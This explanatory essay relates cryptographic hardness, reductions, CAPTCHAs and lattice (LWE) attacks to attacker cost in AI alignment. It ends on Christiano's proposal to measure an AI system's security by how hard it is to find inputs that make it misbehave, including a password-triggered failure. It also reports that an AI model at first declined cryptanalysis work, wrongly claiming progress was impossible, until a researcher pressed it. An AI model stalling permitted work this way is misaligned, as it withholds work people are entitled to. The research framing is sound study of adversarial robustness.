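# Computational hardness as a model for attacker cost in AI alignment

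## How cryptography measures the cost of an attack

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret, and how to establish who sent them, when someone is trying to prevent it. Most of its modern guarantees concern how much computation an attack would take. A cryptographer usually claims that reading a message without the key would take more computation than anyone could carry out, and seldom that it would be impossible. This claim rests on a mathematical problem that many capable people have failed to solve quickly, and on a proof that anyone who could read the message could also solve the problem.

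Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, would like guarantees of the same kind. An AI system might argue dishonestly in front of a human judge or return a false result, and a person might search for an input that makes a well-behaved model misbehave. Researchers would like to know how much work it takes to succeed at such attacks. Some proposals adopt cryptography's proofs and others mostly its vocabulary, so readers need to know the cryptographic standard to tell them apart. The attacker is whoever tries to get a wrong or harmful result past the defender, the honest party whose work must remain practical. In the textbook case, the attacker is a codebreaker and the defender holds a key.

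### Work factor, keys and bits

The work factor of a scheme is the amount of work an attacker must do to succeed. If a cipher's key is a string of 128 random bits and the attacker has no better method than trying every key, there are 2^128 keys to try, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. That rate is generous to the attacker, because the largest supercomputers manage roughly 10^18 single arithmetic operations a second and each guess takes many operations. On average, the attacker would find the right key after trying half of them. Adding one bit to the key doubles the search time.

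That bit adds almost no work for the defender. AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Doubling the key length from 128 to 256 bits therefore gives the defender 40% more work and the attacker 2^128 times as many keys to try. Key length is the simplest example of what cryptographers call a security parameter, a number the defender can raise to make the attacker's work grow much faster than the defender's.

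The defender's only advantage is knowing a secret key of, say, 128 bits. Both sides may own the same machines, and since the nineteenth century the working rule has been to assume that the attacker knows the whole design. The attacker must also be unable to narrow down the possible keys. If the defender picks the key from a list of a million common passwords, the attacker needs at most a million guesses, about 2^20, however long the key is.

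Key length sets only an upper limit on a scheme's security. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, so the figure would drop if someone found a faster attack. For many schemes, the best known attack is already much faster than guessing the key. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Because factoring methods are much faster than trial and error, an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to offer 128 bits of security.

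### From a hard problem to a guarantee

A work factor means little until success is defined. Recovering the key surely counts, but it is less clear whether learning a single word of the message does, or learning only whether it was "yes" or "no". Cryptographers define success with a game between the attacker and a referee. In the standard game for encryption, the referee draws a key at random and encrypts any messages the attacker asks for. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length. The referee flips a fair coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker says which message it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as the distance between his chance of winning and one half.

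This test is strict because the attacker chooses both messages and fails only if he can learn practically nothing from the ciphertext. A designer might not expect that a cipher fails the test if it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker can ask for an encryption of his first message beforehand and compare it with the ciphertext he is given. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced definitions of this kind in the early 1980s, and much of the definitions' value lies in exposing such failures before anyone deploys the scheme.

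Next, we limit the attacker's computation, since an unlimited attacker can win the game against any short key by trying every key. The guarantee is then that no attacker who runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε. A careful statement also limits the attacker's memory and the number of encryptions he may request.

The one-time pad is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which cryptographers call unconditional security. The key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender combines the two bit by bit, flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. For any ciphertext and any message of the same length, exactly one key encrypts that message to that ciphertext. Since all keys are equally likely, seeing the ciphertext leaves every message of that length as probable as it was before. But the two parties need a fresh key as long as everything they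 will ever send, so nearly everyone uses schemes with weaker guarantees.

A cipher that only has to resist attackers with limited computation can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short key into a long pad, for example 128 bits into a million. An attacker with unlimited computation could distinguish these pads from random strings, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. The hope is that no attacker limited to t steps can. More precisely, for every test D that runs in at most t steps, the probability that D outputs 1 on a pad from the generator must differ by at most ε from the probability that it outputs 1 on a truly random string. Two sources of data that meet this condition are computationally indistinguishable, which means that nobody with a realistic computer can tell them apart, even if they are very different mathematically.

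The claim that the generator meets this condition is a hardness assumption. A hardness assumption is an unproven claim that no algorithm within a stated budget can solve randomly drawn instances of a given problem with more than a stated small probability. Here, each instance is a string, and the problem is to determine where the string came from.

A reduction connects the assumption to the cipher by proving that any successful attack on the scheme can be used to solve the problem. For the stretched pad, the proof is short enough to give in full. Take the simple version of the game, in which the attacker sees one ciphertext, and assume that he wins with probability 1/2 + ε. We are given a string and must decide whether it is random or came from the generator. Acting as the referee, we take the attacker's two messages, pick one by coin flip, encrypt it with the string as the pad, and see whether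 he guesses which one we picked. If the string is truly random, the cipher is a one-time pad and he wins exactly half the time. If it came from the generator, he wins with probability 1/2 + ε. We answer "generator" whenever he wins, so we give that answer with probability ε higher for generator output than for random strings, and the test takes barely longer than the attack. If no test that fast can distinguish the two with a gap of ε, then no such attacker exists.

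This argument uses the attacker only through its inputs and outputs. *Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* (Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, 2016) describes such reductions as black-box. Much of their appeal is that the proof covers methods nobody has thought of yet, including attacks found by training a model instead of writing a program.

### What a reduction loses

The reduction for the stretched pad is tight, because an attack on the cipher gives an attack on the generator that is about as strong. Many reductions give a weaker attack than the one they start with. Suppose the defender uses the generator 2^30 times, about a billion, each time with a new key, and the attacker wins if he can tell the whole collection of pads from a collection of random strings. To bound his chances, consider a series of collections that begins with all the pads generated and replaces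 one pad at a time with a random string until all are random. If the attacker's behaviour changes by ε between the first collection and the last, it changes by an average of ε/2^30 at each step. A reduction that puts its mystery string at a random place in the series therefore gets a test with a gap of ε/2^30, about a billion times weaker than the original attack.

We can express this in bits by measuring security as the ratio of an attack's time to its advantage. If we assume that every test on a single pad needs a ratio of at least 2^128, the proof shows only that every attack on the collection needs at least 2^128 / 2^30 = 2^98, so a 128-bit assumption gives a 98-bit guarantee. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^98 steps take about ten thousand years, which is still a long time but about a billion times shorter than 2^128 steps would take.

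In this case the loss is real and not just a weakness of the proof, because an attacker with a billion pads can compare each guess against all of them at once and expects to find one of the keys after about 2^98 guesses. For other schemes, nobody knows an attack that exploits the gap, and practitioners disagree about whether to use longer keys to compensate for it. A cautious designer who wants 128 bits of security from this reduction uses a 158-bit key.

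### Guarantees at one size and guarantees in the limit

These security claims can be stated concretely or asymptotically. A concrete statement fixes the size of the key and gives numbers, as above. An asymptotic statement lets the security parameter n grow. The defender's work may grow only polynomially, like n² or n³, and the scheme counts as secure if every polynomial-time attacker's advantage eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and so on for every power of n. Asymptotic statements are cleaner and easier to prove, but they hold only for sufficiently large n and don't establish whether the n used in a particular device is large enough.

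An attack can be a large asymptotic improvement and still need more computation in practice than older attacks. At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published mathematical results that its Claude model had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hard problems on module lattices, a kind with extra algebraic structure, underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that against the actual standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than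 the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports from the group's assessment that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough against the smallest versions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

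An attack that is much faster than an older one on large keys can be much slower on small ones. In an invented example, an old attack on keys of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log n)^3), with the logarithm to base 2. At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^1000. At n = 8,192, they take 2^2048 and 2^2197. At n = 16,384, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one 2^2744, and the new attack's advantage keeps growing with n. The new attack is therefore an improvement in practice only if deployed keys are larger than the crossover size, which here lies between 8,192 and 16,384.

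The attack still matters. According to CIRG, if the standards grew in a certain way, their quantum security would rise much more slowly than people had believed. Today's keys are as strong as they were, but raising the security parameter by using longer keys, the usual defense against a better attack, now adds less security. CIRG also expects others to improve the attack soon, and it advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

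The same caution applies to the question of whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The effect on cryptography of a proof that P equals NP would depend on how efficiently the problems could then be solved, as Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use, for example if it took n^1000 steps.

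### Hard somewhere and hard on average

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on nearly all instances drawn from a stated distribution. The defender needs average-case hardness, which is the stronger property, because he has to generate keys by a random procedure. Knowing that hard instances exist does not help him if he cannot produce one.

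The exponential time hypothesis was a very important assumption in computer science, but encryption didn't depend on it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. The hypothesis states that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithms. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thought around 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. It also reports that no existing encryption directly breaks. This is expected, because ciphers rely on random instances of other problems.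 Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* also reports that the claimed algorithm is subexponential, not polynomial.

Both companies published versions of the refutation for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A month later, Novaknown objected in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) that OpenAI's checked proof covered a weaker theorem than the one announced, and that no human had confirmed either result. On the same day, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The hypothesis is probably false, but a proof checker certifies only the statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that this is the statement everyone cares about.

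For a few problems, worst-case and average-case hardness are linked. Some lattice problems have a worst-case to average-case reduction, a proof that an algorithm for random instances would yield an algorithm for every instance of a related problem. If that related problem is hard in the worst case, the reduction rules out the possibility that the random procedure happens to produce easy cases. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) questions this assumption for ring-LWE, a popular structured lattice problem. Ring-LWE's well-known hardness proof assumes that problems on "ideal lattices" are hard in the worst case, but the post argues that these problems have been weakened so much that no expert would now advocate building on them.

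### Interactive proofs

Besides breaking secrecy, an attacker may try to convince someone of a false claim. In an interactive proof, a limited verifier questions a more powerful, untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The attacker is a prover with a false claim. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

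A classic example uses two graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. The prover claims that no renaming of the dots turns one graph into the other. The verifier cannot check this by himself if the graphs are large. So he secretly picks one of the graphs at random, renames its dots at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a sufficiently powerful prover can answer correctly every time. If it is false, the renamed copy could equally well have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time.

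An error probability of 1/2 is very high, but repeating the test reduces it quickly. After 40 independent rounds, each with a fresh coin, a lying prover escapes detection with probability 2^-40, less than one in a trillion, while the verifier does 40 times the work of a single round. Like the key in encryption, the verifier's private coin is the one thing the stronger party does not know.

That calculation doesn't depend on the prover's computing power, so the soundness holds against any prover and is called statistical. Computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, usually because a successful lie would require solving a problem assumed to be hard. Designers accept this weaker guarantee because it allows much shorter proofs, such as proofs that a computer ran a program correctly.

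This distinction affects how to interpret a cheating prover's 2^-40 chance of success. In a live exchange, he gets one try, and the verifier knows if he fails. Some protocols instead let the prover derive the questions himself from a public scrambling function. He can then try in private until he gets questions that suit him. This takes about 2^40 attempts, or about a microsecond at 10^18 attempts per second. An exponent of 40 may therefore be enough when the verifier sees every attempt, while 128 is the usual choice when the attacker can work unobserved.

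### Where the guarantee gives out

No one has proved a useful hardness assumption. A proof that factoring is hard, or that any cipher with a short key is secure in the asymptotic sense, would also prove that P differs from NP. Decades of work on that problem have not produced even an agreed place to start, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because cryptography needs at least one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on random inputs, and nobody knows how to derive them from P ≠ NP. Without proof, cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks.

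A scheme's record of resisting attack can be misleading. SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, used maps between elliptic curves and descended from a design published in 2011. In July 2022 the American standards institute, NIST, advanced it to a further round of its competition for quantum-resistant schemes. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that recovered the secret key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. Designers had aimed for roughly 128 bits of security in that version, but an hour on one core is only about 2^43 processor cycles. Even the largest version fell within a day.

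To make the key agreement work, each party had to publish where its secret map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem to recover the secret map from that information. The more general problem, finding such a map without the extra information, remains unbroken. The assumption that failed therefore concerned an easier version of the problem people had in mind when they called the scheme hard, and eleven years of public scrutiny had not shown that the difference mattered. Any reduction from breaking the scheme to that assumption remained valid.

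Unexpected attacks may be more likely in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on secrets in the open, because it seems to need problems with rich algebraic structure. Bitansky and colleagues observe that this structure also makes surprising algorithms possible, and they quote Boaz Barak's worry that public-key cryptography may be an "endangered species". Some evidence from 2026 supports him. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two schemes. The first attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice used by HAWK, a signature scheme under review at NIST. CyberScoop reported that it cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. If that means half the bits, a drop from 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work an attack takes by a factor of 2^64, or about eighteen billion billion. The second attack is on AES, which has much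 less algebra to exploit, and it works only on versions with some of the rounds removed. The November lattice results follow the same pattern, with a new quantum attack on structured lattices and none on unstructured ones. These are only a handful of cases from one company, but they fit what the theory would suggest.

Bits of security also depend on which attacks the person making the estimate knows. Somebody else may know a better one, and a scheme's rating can drop before the public hears why. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 three American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without an immediate and widespread threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries, together with quantum computing,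 a "significant threat".

The referee in the game gives the attacker ciphertexts, but a real attacker can also time the defender's computer, measure how much power it draws or steal the laptop. A proof about the game doesn't cover these attacks. Proofs can also be wrong. Victor Shoup found a gap in the security proof of OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA, years after its publication. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have collected many such cases and argue that "provable security" gives false assurance and distracts people from old-fashioned testing. Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied that rigorous analysis is the only approach compatible with science. Koblitz and Menezes seem right that people take too much assurance from the proofs, but Goldreich seems right that the remedy is rigorous analysis. A reduction replaces a vague question about a complicated system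 with a short mathematical statement that other people can spend years trying to refute. That doesn't make the scheme safe, but it is a real gain even when the statement is refuted.

Anyone who wants to claim a guarantee of this type for an AI system has to answer five questions.

1. What exactly counts as a win for the attacker? A referee should be able to call it.
2. Which problem is assumed hard, and can the defender draw hard instances of it at random?
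3. Does a win provably solve that problem, and how much does the proof lose on the way?
4. Does some parameter raise the attacker's cost faster than the defender's?
5. Has the assumption survived public attack, and from people who had good reason to try?

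## CAPTCHAs and lattice problems: hardness assumptions tested by machine learning

A reduction applies to attackers found by training only if its hardness assumption also applies to them. Trained attackers have tested two such assumptions. The first was that programs could not read distorted pictures as people can. Websites relied on it for two decades to keep out automated visitors, but it has failed. The second is that learning with errors, the lattice problem behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, is hard to solve. Neural networks have so far solved only much easier versions of this problem.

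### A security test built on unsolved AI problems

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, such as a distorted word to type out. The attacker uses a program to open thousands of email accounts, and the defender is the website. A secret key doesn't help the website because it has had no prior contact with its visitors. It must instead set a task that people do easily and programs do badly. A news report of the time, *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, described this as the advantage of AI problems over number theory.

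In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tried to base the security of CAPTCHAs on a hardness assumption, as cryptographers do for ciphers. They define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some stated fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a stated probability. With distorted words, the instances are pictures, the distribution is set by the procedure that picks and distorts a word, and the function returns the word. A program (δ, τ)-solves the problem if it takes at most time τ on any instance and answers a random instance correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program would be hard to find.

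A test qualifies as a CAPTCHA if enough people can pass it and a reduction turns any program that passes more often than a stated rate into a (δ, τ)-solution of a hard AI problem. In one such puzzle, the test-taker sees two pictures and must decide whether the second is a distorted version of the first. We can use a program that does this well to find the original of a distorted picture. We pair the picture with every image in the collection, run the program on each pair, and choose at random among the images it accepts. With 1,000 images and a program that is right about 99% of pairs, we expect about ten false matches beside the true one, so we find the original roughly one time in ten and need 1,000 calls to do it. In the more common puzzle, the test-taker must label a single distorted picture, so passing the test is the same as solving the AI problem.

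The paper also shows how setting several puzzles can widen a gap between people and programs. If people solve 95% of puzzles and the best program solves half, a website can set 20 puzzles and require 15 correct answers. People then pass more than 99.9% of the time and the program about 2%. The number of puzzles is the nearest thing a CAPTCHA has to a security parameter, but increasing it helps only while people outperform programs. Making the puzzles themselves harder for programs soon makes them harder for people too, whereas a cipher's designer can lengthen the key without asking anything new of the user.

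Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a "win-win situation" because either the AI problem stays unsolved and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody solves it and AI has advanced. They had the history of cryptography in mind, where ciphers had given people a reason to look for better factoring algorithms. In *Up to the Challenge*, another news report from the time, von Ahn said he wanted people to break CAPTCHAs "because we want people to do good AI". But the two gains go to different parties, since a website that has lost its protection gets nothing from better image recognition.

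### How the CAPTCHA assumption failed

The first notable break predates the paper. In September 2002, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, had a program that read Gimpy, a distorted-word puzzle then protecting Yahoo's registration page. The published version of the program read the one-word puzzle 92% of the time and a harder puzzle with several overlapping words 33% of the time.

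Designers later moved from text to photographs. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows a grid of pictures and asks the visitor to pick out the ones with a given object, such as traffic lights. An early deep-learning attack by Sivakorn and colleagues reached 70.78% accuracy at 19 seconds a challenge, according to the history in *Robot Visions* (2026). *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported passing 656 of 788 challenges (83.25%) at about 20 seconds each.

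In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported solving 100% of the challenges. They give the previous best as 68–71%, which leaves out the 2021 figure. They used an ordinary design based on YOLOv8, a freely available family of image recognisers. For puzzles made of separate pictures, they tuned a model on about 14,000 labelled images covering 13 kinds of object. For puzzles that cut one large picture into squares, they used an existing model unchanged. They found no significant difference between the number of challenges people and the program had to solve, so designers had no measured human advantage to build on.

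By 2026, programs routinely solved CAPTCHAs. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its solver passed all 100 of its sessions, which involved 206 puzzles, on Google's live demonstration page. That result is compatible with a true pass rate of around 97%, and a demonstration page may be more lenient than a bank's login page, but even with both caveats the assumption that CAPTCHAs are hard for machines fails.

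The remaining protection seems to come from visitors' browsing records rather than the AI problem. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history to decide whether a visitor is human. The 2003 definition required the test's program to be public so that the test's security would depend only on the AI problem. Checking browsing records may well stop some attackers, but the reduction cannot be used to estimate how many. The reduction also never covered attackers who pay people to solve the puzzles, a service that companies have offered for around a dollar per thousand.

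AI did advance, as the second half of the win-win argument predicted, but the image recognisers that beat reCAPTCHA had been built for general use, and breaking it was a side effect. The puzzles' designers had relied on slow progress in the main direction of a whole research field.

### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a list of secret numbers from many equations with small random errors. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed number q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. In a small example, q is 17 and the secret is x = 3, y = −2. For each equation, the defender picks random coefficients, works out the right-hand side, adds a random error of −1, 0 or 1, and publishes the result.

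| Left-hand side | True value mod 17 | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| 5x + y | 13 | 14 |
| 2x + 9y | 5 | 4 |
| 11x + 4y | 8 | 8 |
| 7x + 12y | 14 | 15 |

Solving the first two equations with the true values gives the secret, x = 3 and y = −2. Solving them with the published values gives x = 6 and y = 1, because elimination multiplies and combines the small errors into large ones. The third equation shows that this answer is wrong, since 11 × 6 + 4 × 1 leaves remainder 2 and the published value is 8. An attacker can instead try all 289 pairs, and only (3, −2) fits every published value to within 1.

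In general, the secret is a vector s of n numbers, and each sample consists of a random vector a and the value b = a·s + e mod q, where e is a small random error. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses q = 3,329 and 512 secret numbers, each an integer from −3 to 3, which gives 7^512, or about 2^1437, possible secrets. The best known attacks are vastly faster than trying them all, but still far too slow to be practical.

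The lists of right-hand sides that fit some secret exactly form a regular grid, called a lattice. In the example, (13, 5, 8, 14) is a grid point and the published (14, 4, 8, 15) lies just beside it, so finding the secret means finding the nearest grid point. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe* (2022) illustrates why this can be hard, using the grid made by adding and subtracting copies of (101, 19) and (235, 44). Both points are far from the origin, but seven copies of the first minus three of the second give (2, 1), which is close to it. A computer finds such combinations at once in two dimensions, but the known methods take exponentially long to find good ones in several hundred dimensions.

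The assumption is that no algorithm within the stated budget can tell LWE samples from samples in which b is random, except with a small advantage. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005 and gave it a worst-case to average-case reduction. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a variant, Module-LWE, which replaces single numbers with polynomials. This makes keys about ten times smaller, according to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026). Module-LWE also has a reduction, but the worst-case problems in it concern lattices with the same extra structure, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes. An algorithm that exploits this structure could therefore undermine Module-LWE without affecting plain LWE.

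### Neural networks as codebreakers

LWE looks a little like a machine-learning exercise, with many noisy examples (a, b) linked by a hidden rule. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that a good enough model can learn such a rule despite the noise, while the LWE assumption is that here it can't. *SALSA* (2022) tested this assumption with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The attacker trains the network to predict b from a, using many samples that share one secret. If its predictions become better than chance, the attacker compares them on related inputs. For instance, if changing one entry of a doesn't change the predicted b, the matching entry of the secret is probably zero.

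The first version recovered secrets of up to 128 0s and 1s, with only three or four 1s. Its successors first ran lattice reduction, the classical technique for finding short combinations of vectors, on the training data. In 2023, PICANTE reached 350 numbers with up to 60 1s. Later that year, VERDE reached 512 and could also handle secrets with some negative entries. At these sizes, both used a q in the billions or more. With errors of the same size, a larger q makes the problem much easier, so a problem of dimension 512 in these experiments is much easier than one of the same dimension in ML-KEM.

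*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison at the dimension and modulus of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. The secrets were still artificially sparse, with nearly every entry set to zero. SALSA and a method called Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours. A standard classical attack, which searches for one unusually short lattice vector, had recovered none after more than 1,100 hours. This advantage can't be credited to neural networks alone, because Cool and Cruel doesn't use one. It guesses the few entries that remain hard to recover after lattice reduction and finds the rest with ordinary statistics.

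There are roughly 2^100 secrets with 11 non-zero entries out of 512, so recovering one is an achievement. But a secret drawn by ML-KEM's procedure has about 350 non-zero entries, and the chance that it has 11 or fewer is below 2^-700, so no user will generate such a key by accident. The work matters more for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, because designers of these systems have proposed sparse secrets to save time.

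Later papers have extended these attacks without changing the overall result. *NoMod* (2025) attacks Module-LWE by treating the wrap-around of modular arithmetic as a kind of corrupted data, and again succeeds on sparse secrets. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) addresses a known limit of earlier attacks, which fail when more than three non-zero entries lie in the part of the secret that lattice reduction leaves hard. Using 400 million synthetic samples, it finds that more training data, and more repetition of the same data, make it possible to recover denser secrets, and it fits a scaling law to the trend. Each extra non-zero entry requires more data, which is roughly what someone who believes the hardness assumption would predict.

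### AI systems that look for better algorithms

SALSA trains a new network for each secret. An AI system can also look for an algorithm that breaks every key, as a mathematician would, and in 2026 this approach was far more productive.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that human experts had reviewed for more than two years, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Its supervisor, a theoretical computer scientist who was not a lattice specialist, mostly managed the project. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition, as Keyfactor reports. For about the same price, the model sped up the best attacks on seven of AES-128's ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result affects a deployed standard.

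Other results came closer to attacking LWE. In the same month, a researcher working with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found a quantum algorithm for a relative of LWE, published as *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean quantum samples, but the known reductions from LWE supply only a polynomial number, so it does not attack standard LWE.

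Anthropic's November algorithm applies to some versions of Module-LWE. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that moving to longer polynomials would expose the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards to it. Those standards instead scale by adding more polynomials of length 256. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

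No published AI result breaks a standard cryptographic assumption at the key sizes people use. The unpublished results are harder to judge. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the discoveries behind December's official warnings to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and treats them as distinct from the lattice papers. Several cryptographers guessed that the discoveries concern P-256, an elliptic curve found in a little more than half of the web certificates issued the month before. Channel NewsAsia's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the two companies began to abandon P-256 within days, and quotes a cryptographer who saw no sign of a practical break. If the guess is right, the damage is to older cryptography that a large quantum computer would break anyway. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable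 cryptography* reports that NIST has reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards.

### Which algorithms an assumption covers

The LWE assumption applies to every algorithm that fits within a given compute budget, including a trained network, however it was found. The budget has to include training, because otherwise an attacker could do any amount of work during training without it being counted. If the assumption is true, no change of architecture or other improvement will make SALSA work against ML-KEM within that budget.

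The CAPTCHA assumption was about the programs of 2003 and what experts thought of the prospects for better ones. Von Ahn and colleagues defended this by pointing out that cryptography also relies on expert consensus, since researchers merely agree that large numbers are hard to factor. They were right that both assumptions rest on expert agreement, but the experts agree on different things. If someone factored large numbers quickly tomorrow, that would show the factoring assumption had been false all along. When Plesner and colleagues passed every reCAPTCHA, it was still true that no program could do so in 2003, but that fact no longer protected anyone.

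The CAPTCHA assumption could not have been strengthened to say that no program, present or future, can read the pictures. People must be able to solve a CAPTCHA, usually within seconds, and the human brain is a physical system running on about 20 watts. Unless brains do something that computers cannot imitate, a program that passes must exist, and the only question is when someone will find it. No comparable argument is known for LWE, because neither people nor anything else in nature is known to recover the secrets.

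AI-driven mathematics could overturn the LWE assumption just as AI-driven image recognition overturned the CAPTCHA. The LWE assumption covers every algorithm, which makes it no more likely to be true and, if anything, easier to refute, because one algorithm from any source is enough. The exponential time hypothesis also covered every algorithm, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached nearly the same disproof of it on the same day. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, called the coincidence a complete shock. IT-Administrator reports that slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, which need no quantum computer, already build on the refutation.

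Still, the reply is weaker than it seems. Progress in AI was bound to defeat CAPTCHAs eventually, because a solution existed and the field was heading towards it. It can defeat LWE only if a fast algorithm exists, however good AI becomes at mathematics. Defenders can also respond to a partial success against LWE. They can lengthen the key if an attack is merely faster, or give up the polynomial structure and accept larger keys if that structure turns out to be the weak point. A website has less room to make its CAPTCHAs harder, because human visitors must still be able to solve them.

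The reply weakens the evidence for the assumption more. Cryptographers trust LWE because able people have tried to break it for two decades and failed, but the HAWK result shows that two years of expert review may reveal less than 60 hours of work by a 2026 model. The record of human failure is therefore weaker evidence than it was, though failed attacks by AI systems can make up for some of the loss. Anthropic told outside reviewers that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, went further, saying in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts by the best AI models are the only thing that would increase trust in cryptography.

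How strongly a model's failure to break a system suggests that the system is secure depends on the effort put into the attempt, which outsiders mostly don't know. CIRG has asked the AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Until they do, a report that a model found nothing could describe a year of computing or an attempt dropped after one afternoon. Mythos Preview at first declined to work on AES on the grounds that further progress was impossible, and found its attack only after a researcher told it to keep looking.

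## The difficulty of finding a bad input as a measure of security

The designers of CAPTCHAs and lattice schemes picked a problem that looked hard and built on it, whereas someone securing an AI system starts from the system itself. That system may behave well on nearly every input people give it and still behave badly on a few. An attacker searches for those few inputs, and his work factor is the amount of searching he has to do.

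In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring an AI system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, and raising that difficulty in steps until no attacker could carry out the search. He called this task security amplification. It is the most direct attempt to bring the idea of attacker cost into alignment, though he presented it as a research problem with a candidate solution and no proofs.

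### What security amplification requires

A policy is the rule a system uses to decide what to do with each input. Christiano defines a policy's security as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly, which loosely means that it "fails to do even roughly what we want". This difficulty is different from the share of inputs that are bad, because a rare input can be easy to find. If a system fails only when given one twenty-letter password, random testing will almost never reveal the flaw, but an attacker who has seen the password can trigger it on the first try.

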